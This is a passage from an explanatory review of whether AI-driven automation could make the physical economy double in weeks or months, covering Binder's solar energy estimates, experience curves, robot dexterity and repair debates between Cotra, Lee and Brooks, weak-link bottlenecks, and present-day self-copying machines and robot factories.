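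| Grid and factories, without delays | 13 days |
| Grid and factories, with delays | 16 days |
| Grid and factories of today's kind, without delays | 32 days |

Binder also estimates that the four designs he considers would double in about ten days to a month even if materials were delayed twelve days at every link in the supply chain.

### Whether the rest of the economy could keep up

The 16-day limit applies only to the energy system, and the whole economy could take much longer to double. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, and leaves open whether they would set a tighter limit. With present methods and fossil fuels, free energy would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half.

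An advanced chip, for example, now spends about 90 days in the factory. In that time, an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow about 50-fold, and anything tied up in the chip from the start couldn't contribute to that growth. Binder assumes elsewhere that AI could cut the 90 days to 30, during which the economy would grow only about fourfold. The economy could still double every 16 days if chips were a small enough part of it, but nobody has done a calculation for chips or robots as detailed as Binder's for solar power.

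The energy system needs double-layer perovskite panels, which manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale, and batteries with a catalyst that would have to last a year but has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder had Claude estimate how long each factory would take to build, and most of the answers were two to three weeks. Even Tesla's Shanghai plant took at least eight times as long. The low energy requirement is better supported than the speed of construction, because it is a total over many materials, and an error in one would change it only a little.

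### Extrapolating from past cost reductions

Forethought bases its argument on experience curves rather than a particular design. Production usually becomes cheaper as companies gain experience, and an experience curve describes how much the cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If halving the cost of robots and factories doubles their growth rate, the curve also predicts how growth will accelerate.

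Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many doublings it takes for costs to halve, and these differ widely. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between one and ten for chemicals, and between one and 2.5 for hardware. For computer chips it is only 0.2, which they treat as an outlier. They have no trustworthy data on robots, but think the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled.

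Suppose the economy starts out doubling once a year, and its doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years and the three after that take 0.75 years. The total, 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, approaches six years, at which point output would in theory be infinite.

An economy that starts out doubling every year must grow 52 times as fast to double every week. Reaching that speed would take about 17 doublings, which would raise output to about 130,000 times today's level. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that solar power on Earth could supply only about 3,000 times the energy the economy now uses. To reach weekly doubling within that limit, the economy would need to produce over 40 times as much per unit of energy as it does today. That seems out of reach for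 bulk metals, though lighter products would help.

The result depends heavily on the experience curve. The last column of the table below assumes that energy use grows at the same rate as output and that the growth rate rises smoothly.

| Doublings of output needed to double the growth rate | Time until output would be infinite | Doublings before the economy doubles weekly | Doubling time when output is 3,000 times as large |
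|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 6 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 6 years | 17 | 25 days |
| 5 | 10 years | 29 | 74 days |

The limit of 3,000 may also be too high. Reaching it would mean turning nearly half the sunlight the Earth absorbs into useful energy, so panels would have to cover much of the ocean and be far more efficient than today's. Binder estimates that his panels could supply 6,000 terawatts, about 330 times present use, if they covered all the land on Earth. With the middle experience curve, the economy would be doubling about every seven and a half weeks when it ran out of land.

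A more basic problem is that experience curves measure cost in money, which includes wages. The cost of American goods fell for seventy years as machines replaced workers, yet Binder's figures show that the rate at which the economy could have grown if labour were free more than halved over the same period. Companies mostly learned to save labour, often by using more equipment. Engineers in an automated economy would instead try to save equipment. They might succeed, but the historical curve is not direct evidence of how fast.

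One reader of the note suggested that superhuman engineers would learn more from each doubling than people have. That is plausible, but some learning depends on slow experiments, and an economy that doubles every few weeks leaves little time for them between doublings.

#### Why the starting stock matters

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that the number of robots could be doubling in less than a day before it reached the most the Earth could support. They start from about 100,000 humanoid robots, roughly the number ever made, and suppose that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each. That billionfold increase would take about 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings in the number of robots, it would be a thousand times as high at the end as at the start, and a doubling time of one year would fall to about nine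 hours. Under the most favourable curve, the doubling time would fall below one second.

The billionfold increase is possible only because so few humanoid robots exist today. Steelworks, mines and power plants start from the world's present stock, and if energy limits them to growing 3,000-fold, they can double only 11 or 12 times. Companies have also already made vast amounts of steel, so each further doubling of experience takes far more production than it does for robots. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of equipment could slow growth if they improved less quickly. On the middle curve, starting from industry as a whole gives a doubling time of 25 days instead of nine hours.

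### What living things show about speed

Davidson and Hadshar also point to animals. A fruit fly egg becomes an adult in seven days at 29 °C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so in ideal conditions a population can double in about a day. A rat population takes about six weeks to double. Both animals have brains, which matters because machines that rebuild an economy would need to sense their surroundings and do complicated tasks. The fastest algae double in a few hours using sunlight for energy.

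These organisms prove that physics allows replication in less than a year, but not that an industrial economy could replicate as fast. Fruit flies and rats eat food made by other organisms, so they have low closure. Algae make nearly everything they need from simple materials, but they don't produce electricity, smelt metal or move energy over long distances. Forethought also notes that nobody can program a fruit fly like a computer.

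Forethought treats the animals' doubling times as roughly the fastest that machines could achieve. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible replicator. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help show that machines with much more to build could match a fly's doubling time.

Another reader proposed combining biology with industry. Engineered organisms could multiply as fast as flies, then merge and metamorphose into large workers that would build ordinary mines and factories. This might avoid complicated supply chains, but the workers would still have to build chip factories and power plants.

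### Smaller machines and nanotechnology

Small machines can work faster because their parts travel shorter distances. An engineer who commented on Binder's series made his own rough estimate for a machine shop that copies itself. He thought most industrial processes would run five times as fast at a fifth of the size, with exceptions including ovens and electric motors. Shrinking the equipment that much helped cut his estimated doubling time from about a year to about five weeks. Tiny factories would make tiny goods, but enough of them together could build larger ones.

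The last and most advanced stage of the industrial explosion would be nanotechnology, which Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* calls "atomically precise manufacturing". The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea at length in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

The chemist Richard Smalley argued in the early 2000s that a machine could not build things by placing atoms one at a time, because its fingers would also be made of atoms. They would be too thick to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they were holding. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build molecules with great precision. Living cells support him on the general point, but they build a limited range of materials, mostly in water, and nobody has made a machine that can assemble a wide range of industrial products atom by atom.

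Binder's solar design does not use nanotechnology, but he considers whether nanotechnology would face the same limits. Batteries made atom by atom would still store energy in chemical bonds of the same strength, and cables would still need enough metal to carry the current. If the economy had to store power overnight and send it across a country, he thinks doubling would still take weeks. If every machine could instead use energy where it was collected, panel thickness would set the limit, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days for the energy system.

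### Materials and waste heat

Rapid growth would use up some materials early. Binder's panels need caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts, between five and six times present energy use. He suggests taking iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. Copper would last longer. A 1,000-terawatt system would need about nine-tenths of today's copper reserves, and one covering all land would need over three times the known resources. These amounts are for one set of equipment, which lasts only a year, so the economy would have to recycle nearly all of these materials or keep finding more.

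Nuclear power, including fusion, would take much less land than solar power, and one reader of the Forethought note expected fusion to beat it. But all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly redirect heat that the Earth receives anyway (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*), whereas nuclear and fossil fuels add to it. Dark solar panels can still warm the planet somewhat if they cover bright sand or ice.

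Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that energy use would have to grow about 22,000-fold for the added heat to bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. That would take 67 years at 15 percent a year, the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI, but just over 14 years if energy use doubled every year. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable well before it reached that temperature.

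Waste heat sets a more useful limit. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1 percent more heat warms it by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7 °C, ignoring climate feedbacks. That 1 percent is 1,200 terawatts, which is 67 times present energy use, or about six doublings. After three more doublings, the warming would be between 5 and 6 °C. An economy that doubled every 16 days would complete those last three doublings in seven weeks.

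### Growth beyond the Earth

Industry could escape these limits by moving into space. Forethought estimates that collecting all of the Sun's output would provide about a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth. That would allow 30 more doublings.

Heat is hard to shed in space because there is no air or water to carry it away. Zhu and Zhu emphasise that equipment in orbit can cool itself only by radiation and would need radiators covering several square kilometres. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so each gigawatt of heat requires a little over one square kilometre of panel, even if the panel absorbs no sunlight. Factories would have to make the radiators too, which would lengthen the payback time.

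Distance would slow growth too. A six-month voyage to Mars would take as long as 26 weekly doublings. An economy that relied on shipments between planets could not double every week, although a separate economy on each planet might for a while if local materials and energy met all its needs.

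## The case that physical production will stay slow

All the growth rates in the last two sections are for an economy that is already fully automated. Most sceptics expect machines to take decades to learn all the work that production needs, or never to learn some of it. A different objection is that output would grow slowly even after full automation, because something other than labour would run short. The distinction matters because an economy that automated late could still double every year afterwards.

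### Two forecasts of self-sufficient AI

In a 2026 exchange in Asterisk magazine, Cotra predicted that self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never arrive.

Lee and Cotra differ less about how quickly companies could build robots once they had a good design. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots. Cotra points out that manufacturers already make perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. If that number doubled every year, they would have built about 10 million after 10 years, 100 million after a little over 13 and a billion after 17, which fits Lee's range. Cotra's forecast can be shorter partly because she thinks AI could sustain itself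 with only millions of robots.

The larger disagreement is about whether today's robots are the start of that trend. Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful now mainly because their software is poor, so better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee thinks their hardware isn't good enough either. Cotra thinks very capable AI might also direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find something that works, but thinks it could take decades.

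### Hands and touch

Lee's first doubt about robot bodies concerns the hand. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument at length in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. He describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were numb, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and Brooks thinks robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has built.

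Tesla and Figure, which make humanoid robots, hope their robots will learn dexterity from videos of people at work, much as language models learned from text. Brooks thinks the comparison fails. AI learned speech, images and text from recordings, after people had spent a long time working out how to record and transmit them in a form others could understand. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Video doesn't capture touch, and nobody has a comparable way to record it. Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

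The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A robotics researcher who commented on the essay noted that the woman, who had relied on touch all her life, needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. He also said that his laboratory's robot hands, which use flexible materials, can handle objects for long periods without sensors. He agreed with Brooks about humanoids, however. Brooks told another reader that he objected only to training robots with ordinary cameras, not to using other sensors. His argument therefore doesn't rule out better methods, including any that superhuman AI might invent.

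Brooks has not become more optimistic since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he kept an older forecast that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

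Binder replies that production needs dexterity today only because people designed every process around human hands. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch, and a robot could have its tools fixed directly to its arm. Many of these people still have one good hand, so the comparison slightly overstates what robots could do without dexterity. But Lee also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though the machines they use might need bigger knobs. Redesigning every existing factory would take a long time, but new factories could suit robots from the start, and after three doublings seven-eighths of all factories would be new.

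### Durability and repair

Lee also worries about how long robots last. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee says a robot would not be worth buying if a motor in its elbow wore out every week and it had to go back to the factory.

To be worth buying, a robot would have to last long enough to earn back its price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour at $30 an hour would do so in six weeks. If it had to be scrapped after one week, it would cost six times as much as its work was worth, but if it only needed a new $1,000 motor every week, the motors would cost just a fifth of what it earned. Who fits the motors matters more than their price. Frequent breakdowns would slow growth only somewhat if other robots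 could do the repairs, but if only people could, every new robot would add to the demand for human labour.

Robot prices may never fall the way computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that a machine that lifts real loads cannot keep shrinking. Brooks guesses that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall to a quarter. But fast growth doesn't require prices to fall as they did for computers. Even at ten times the cost assumed in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robots and computing would allow a doubling in about 18 months.

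### From prototype to widespread use

Lee bases his forecast largely on machines he has reported on. Six years before the exchange, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects some mix of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot food delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out and a remote operator who can take over.

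Robotaxis have also spread slowly. Lee says the software of Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, was handling 99 percent of situations correctly ten years ago, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes. According to Brooks, Waymo operated in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, but in May 2026 it pulled back from driving on freeways after several safety incidents. Its cars still get help from remote staff and from gig workers, who do things like shut doors that passengers left open.

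These examples show how long the last few failures can take to fix, but a robotaxi also has to be safe around the public. A robot in a mine with no people could be allowed more mistakes. Falls are likewise a minor problem in an empty factory but a serious one in a nursing home. Brooks warns people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because one twice as tall as today's small humanoids needs at least eight times the energy to balance and can injure someone when it falls.

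Some complicated machines have spread quickly. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how fast SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket. The cumulative number of launches grew by 38 percent a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology. At that rate the total doubles about every two years, roughly half as fast as Binder's estimate for a whole economy. The comparison is inexact, because SpaceX had to find human workers but could buy what it needed from the rest of the economy.

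Lee expects companies to keep combining specialised machines with people. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person brings it parts and repairs it. He would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good, because they could take over the remaining work. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She also wants someone to count the people needed to keep today's AI systems running, including those in mines and power plants, and guesses there are tens of millions.

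### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. People pick up this tacit knowledge through practice and find it hard to write down.

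Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AI on these tasks while the workers are still there. They would have good reason to, because AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can make. AI may also become good enough at learning to work out an unfamiliar task from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the task badly at first. Lee agrees that people will try, but he suspects that most routine work in chip factories is already automated and that new factories are limited by a lack of expertise rather than a lack of workers.

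Lee's thought experiment removes all the experts at once, which is harsher than what would probably happen, since a company automating its factory could keep them until the machines no longer needed help. Cotra's second answer is harder to judge. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get only four rounds of trial and error a year, though it could run many tests in each round. Superhuman AI might learn more from each test, or measure chips before they were finished, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

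The same difficulty could arise with thousands of less profitable parts, because nobody has much reason to train AI on each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these. She compares them with language models, which learned to write essays, answer questions and program around the same time because they trained on a wide range of text.

### How long adoption takes

Even a machine that works perfectly changes little until people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy as earlier technologies did. They divide the process into three stages, which a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, illustrates with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt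 the tool throughout their work is diffusion, which has hardly begun.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have continued to argue that AI's effects will be gradual. In May 2025 they wrote that no level of AI capability would lead to sudden effects. According to daily.dev's summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published that September, distinguishes instant access to AI tools from real integration, which takes time. Narayanan, in slides titled "AI as Normal Technology" for a World Bank conference, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

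This is mostly an argument that change will come late. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan's comments as predicting that AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of their work over a few decades. Another critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects can arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

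Binder accepts that adoption takes time but calls a delay of a few years a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects companies to adopt it more quickly than they adopted cars or trains, since it would be more like hiring skilled workers. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that adoption would take only a few years, but their argument applies best to existing firms that have to change how they work. A company that built new mines and factories for robots would have no existing practices to change, though it would still need land, permits and customers.

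### How one slow task can limit the others

Economists have a more general reason to expect slow growth. If machines speed up most tasks but people still have to do the rest, the slow tasks, called bottlenecks or weak links, eventually determine how much the economy can produce. Economists call it a Baumol effect when growth slows because an essential part of the economy is hard to improve. That part takes up a growing share of spending as other things get cheaper.

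A simple formula shows how this works. Let *A* be the amount of machine work and *L* the amount of human work. Both start at 1, and people do 5 percent of the tasks:

output = 1/(0.95/*A* + 0.05/*L*)

If machine work increases tenfold and human work stays the same, output rises to 1/(0.095 + 0.05), or 6.9. As machine work grows without limit, 0.95/*A* approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1/0.05, or 20. The last column of the table below shows output if the people who used to do the other 95 percent of tasks move to the remaining 5 percent, raising *L* to 20.

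| Machine work | Output if human work stays at 1 | Output if human work rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 290 |
| No limit | 20 | 400 |

Growth would slow well before output reached 20. If machine work doubled every year and human work stayed at 1, output would grow by 90 percent in the first year, 37 percent in the fifth and 7 percent in the eighth. Machine work could not keep doubling if making machines required the same scarce human work.

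Waymo had a problem of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco. Brooks reports that the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked for help at once that some blocked the streets while they waited for an answer. Waymo responded by changing the software so that the cars needed less help.

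#### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

The last column corresponds to Binder's reply that freed workers could do the remaining one task in 20 until AI learned it. He allows for 20-fold growth before labour runs short, with human and machine work growing together. In the formula, output is likewise 20 when *A* and *L* are both 20. This differs from the ceiling of 20 in the middle column, because extra machines could then raise output further, towards 400.

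If the last tasks need specialists, such as people who can keep a chip factory running, the economy is back in the middle column.

#### Services that only people can provide

Binder also replies that human services need not limit the making of machines. People may always want human singers and babysitters, whose services will become expensive compared with manufactured goods, but making steel doesn't require those services. The 5 percent in the formula should therefore count only the tasks that people must do in mines, factories, power plants and the businesses that supply them. If there are no such tasks, machine production can keep doubling however slowly human services grow.

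This is a good reply to the argument about services but not to Lee's, because the jobs he has in mind, such as repairing robots, mining and running chip factories, are all part of making machines.

#### How much depends on the formula

The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, people and machines must work in fixed proportions, while above one, neither is essential. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for labour and equipment in the United States, so the formula's value is towards the low end.

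With 5 percent of tasks left to people and workers free to move into them, the formula gives a largest possible increase in output ranging from 89-fold, at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one third, to 64 million-fold, at about 0.83. The highest figures mean little, since energy and materials would run out long before output grew that much. It is also unclear whether elasticities estimated from today's factories apply when machines can do nearly everything. The formula shows how a few essential human tasks can stop growth, but not how soon that would happen.

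### How quickly the bottlenecks would disappear

Forecasts of AI's economic effects over the next decade mostly assume that it will take over few tasks. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1 percent higher on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent higher on Aghion and Bunel's.

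Estimates of this kind multiply the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5 percent of work by 15 percent, productivity would rise by about 0.75 percent. Binder objects that one such forecast, apparently Acemoglu's, essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. Neither the forecast nor the objection shows how fast an economy would grow if AI affected all work.

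Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if American businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950, there would have been almost no productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines still improving at their old tasks. Another version of their paper lowers the gap to 3 points and finds that 87 percent of the growth would have been lost. In both versions, most growth came from giving machines new tasks, as the weak-link argument predicts.

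In their model, growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher in 2040, and 19 percent higher in 2060, than if growth had stayed steady. They call the numbers very preliminary, mainly because they got the rate of past automation by asking ChatGPT. In one version of the model, machines eventually do every task and income becomes infinite in a finite time. In another, people keep a few tasks forever and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. Growth is similar in both versions for 75 years because automation takes so long. The projection is therefore evidence that explosive growth would come late or not at all, but not that growth would stay slow after full automation.

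Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth can speed up sharply as machines take over the last tasks. The same formula illustrates this if machine work is unlimited, workers can always move to the tasks that remain, and machines take over another 1 percent of all tasks each year. Output grows fourfold in the first 50 years, or about 3 percent a year. In the next 40 years it grows 25-fold, or 8 percent a year. In the five years after that, as the human share of tasks falls from 10 to 5 percent, it grows fourfold again, or 32 percent a year. Someone living through the first 50 years would see ordinary growth, so ordinary growth today is weak evidence about how fast output would grow near the end of the process.

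A long enough delay in reaching full automation would still prevent very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years, or about 12 percent a year. They find it plausible that general-purpose robotics could take a long time, but they think full automation would take at most about 30 to 40 years once AI begins to affect growth noticeably.

### Slow growth after full automation

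Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth of 30 percent a year or more, and judge how likely each is to prevent it. The middle column of the table shows whether each objection is about the timing of automation or about growth afterwards.

| Objection | What it would affect | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Timing | Unlikely |
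| Some tasks take much longer to automate | Timing | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Timing | Unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Either | Very unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment cannot expand fast enough | Growth afterwards | Unlikely |
| New ideas become too hard to find | Growth afterwards | Very unlikely |
| People prefer some things made or done by people | Growth in GDP | Very unlikely |
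| Physical limits stop growth early | Growth afterwards | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Measurement only | Unlikely |

Several unlikely objections can add up to a serious doubt. If five independent objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five were wrong would be only 44 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are not independent, because AI clever enough to get around one obstacle would probably get around others. They consider odds below 20 percent unreasonably low for explosive growth this century, assuming AI can do nearly all work.

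They take shortages of land, energy and equipment most seriously among the objections about growth afterwards. Growth has become about 30 times faster since the beginnings of agriculture, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the rate at which populations can grow. Projecting from that single case gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth becomes ten times faster still. They lower this figure partly because, if AI also did research, growth would accelerate even if doubling all the labour and equipment in the economy raised output by only about 60 percent. They think the real figure is well above that.

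They also compare explosive growth with China's growth, which was about 10 percent a year for long periods and 15 percent at its peak. Twice that peak, or 30 percent a year, would meet their definition of explosive. Binder's yearly doubling would be 100 percent growth, more than six times China's peak, so Erdil and Besiroglu could be right about explosive growth even if Binder's estimate were much too high.

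The cost of AI could slow growth too. In one of their simpler models, an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the hardware to replace a worker costs no more than about $15,000. They estimated that it cost about that much in 2023, using a mid-range figure for the computing power of a human brain and leaving out robot bodies. If AI needed ten times as much computing power, the economy would have to reinvest all its output to grow that fast. They expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

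Even Binder expects a slow start while the economy shifts from consumer goods to machinery. He estimates that if AI that could do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again.

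## What machines can already design, build and manage without people

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could sustain themselves, which depends partly on how much of the work machines can already do. A self-replicating economy would have to design its machines, make and assemble their parts, put them to skilled work and manage the whole operation. Machines can now do some of each job. But in demonstrations, people usually supplied the parts, prepared the workplace or dealt with problems, so each result has to be judged partly by what people contributed.

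### Robots designed by algorithms

*Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms*, published by Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack in 2000, describes a program that evolved robots out of bars, motors and simple artificial neurons. The program started with 200 empty designs, made random changes and favoured the designs that moved furthest across a simulated floor. After hundreds of generations, a 3D printer made the best designs in plastic, and people snapped in the motors. One printed robot moved about as far as its simulated version, but others covered less than half the distance because their limbs slipped.

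Evolution is slow because testing designs shows which ones did well but not why. David Matthews and colleagues used a faster method in *Efficient Automatic Design of Robots* (2023). Their simulator calculated how a small change to any part of a robot's body would affect the distance it travelled, so the program could improve the whole body at once. The program began with a random block of soft material that jiggled but couldn't walk, then adjusted the block's outline, holes and muscle positions. Without being programmed to use legs, it produced a three-legged robot that walked half its own length per second. This took nine rounds of changes and 26 seconds on an ordinary computer.

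The researchers then printed a mould, filled it with silicone rubber and pumped air in and out of the finished robot, which made its legs swell and shrink so that it walked. People had chosen the goal and the material, written the simulator and cast the robot. The air came from an outside pump. Walking across a flat surface is also a much easier goal than loading a furnace reliably for ten years.

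More recent programs design robots that use standard motors and electronics. *Text2Robot*, which engineers at Duke University presented in 2025, turns a written description into a four-legged walking robot within a day. *Agile Legged Locomotion in Reconfigurable Modular Robots* (2025) describes a program that searches for good ways to combine identical legs, each with its own motor, battery and computer. The resulting robots could keep moving after losing limbs. Both programs arranged components that people had designed and made. An industrial economy would also need better motors, furnaces and chip-making machines.

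### Research and engineering

AI has gone further in software research, where it can test ideas without building anything physical, but most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell the AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to study. The news site Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

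An independent test was less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer.

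In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for an automated laboratory, which tested about 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. They said the work cut the cost of making proteins this way by 40 percent. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. Each experiment was small and quick, which makes this kind of research much better suited to AI than testing a new kind of smelter.

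### Machines that copy themselves

Several machines have copied themselves, but always from a supply of ready-made parts. In 2005, Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built robots from ten-centimetre cubes, each with a motor and a computer inside. A stack of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes and assembled another stack of four in about two and a half minutes. People had made the cubes and kept placing them where the robot expected to find them. Von Neumann had imagined a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which a machine copies itself from components floating around it.

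The RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer and colleagues developed at the University of Bath, started with simpler materials. In 2008, one RepRap printed all the plastic parts for another. It could make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the machine. That fraction overstates how close the printer came to copying itself, because the parts it couldn't make included most of the difficult ones.

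Xenobots, tiny clumps of frog cells, can copy themselves. In *Kinematic Self-Replication in Reconfigurable Organisms* (2021), Sam Kriegman and colleagues describe how the clumps swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new swimmers within about five days. Round clumps soon stopped reproducing. An algorithm suggested a C-shaped body, which gathered larger piles and kept reproducing for up to four generations, with researchers supplying fresh cells for each generation. The cells could already grow and stick together, so the xenobots had to do little more than collect them.

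*Robot Metabolism* (2025) describes bar-shaped robots that join through magnets at their ends. Several formed a pyramid, which then picked up another bar and used it as a walking stick to move downhill about two-thirds faster. Such a robot can grow or repair itself with spare bars, but the researchers had made every bar, and none of these machines has made a motor, a battery or a chip.

### Factories where robots help make robots

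Industrial robots have helped make other robots for decades. In IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the computer scientist Toby Walsh describes a plant near Mount Fuji that the Japanese company FANUC has operated since 2001. He writes that robots there assemble other robots day and night, without lights, heating or human supervision. According to a 2003 report in *Business 2.0*, the plant made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. People presumably returned to restock and repair it. The plant shows that machines could do this kind of assembly long before modern AI, provided engineers had planned every movement. It didn't start an industrial explosion, because assembly is only one step in making a robot and FANUC had no reason to make more robots than it could sell.

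Humanoids are harder to assemble than industrial arms. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a German plant where the company Agile Robots makes both. Robots do much of the assembly, but people still do the hardest parts, including the hands and final assembly.

The largest claims come from China, where the robot maker UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), the plant can make 10,000 humanoids a year, and UBTECH's own robots stack, load and carry materials there alongside human staff. Software that UBTECH developed with Siemens schedules production and manages deliveries to the line.

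The phrase "robots making robots" overstates the robots' role. Specialised machines, robot arms and people still do much of the precision assembly, according to *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. The robots that carry materials have wheels instead of legs. MixNews, a Latvian news site, points out that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do. The plant has also yet to show that it can reach its planned output.

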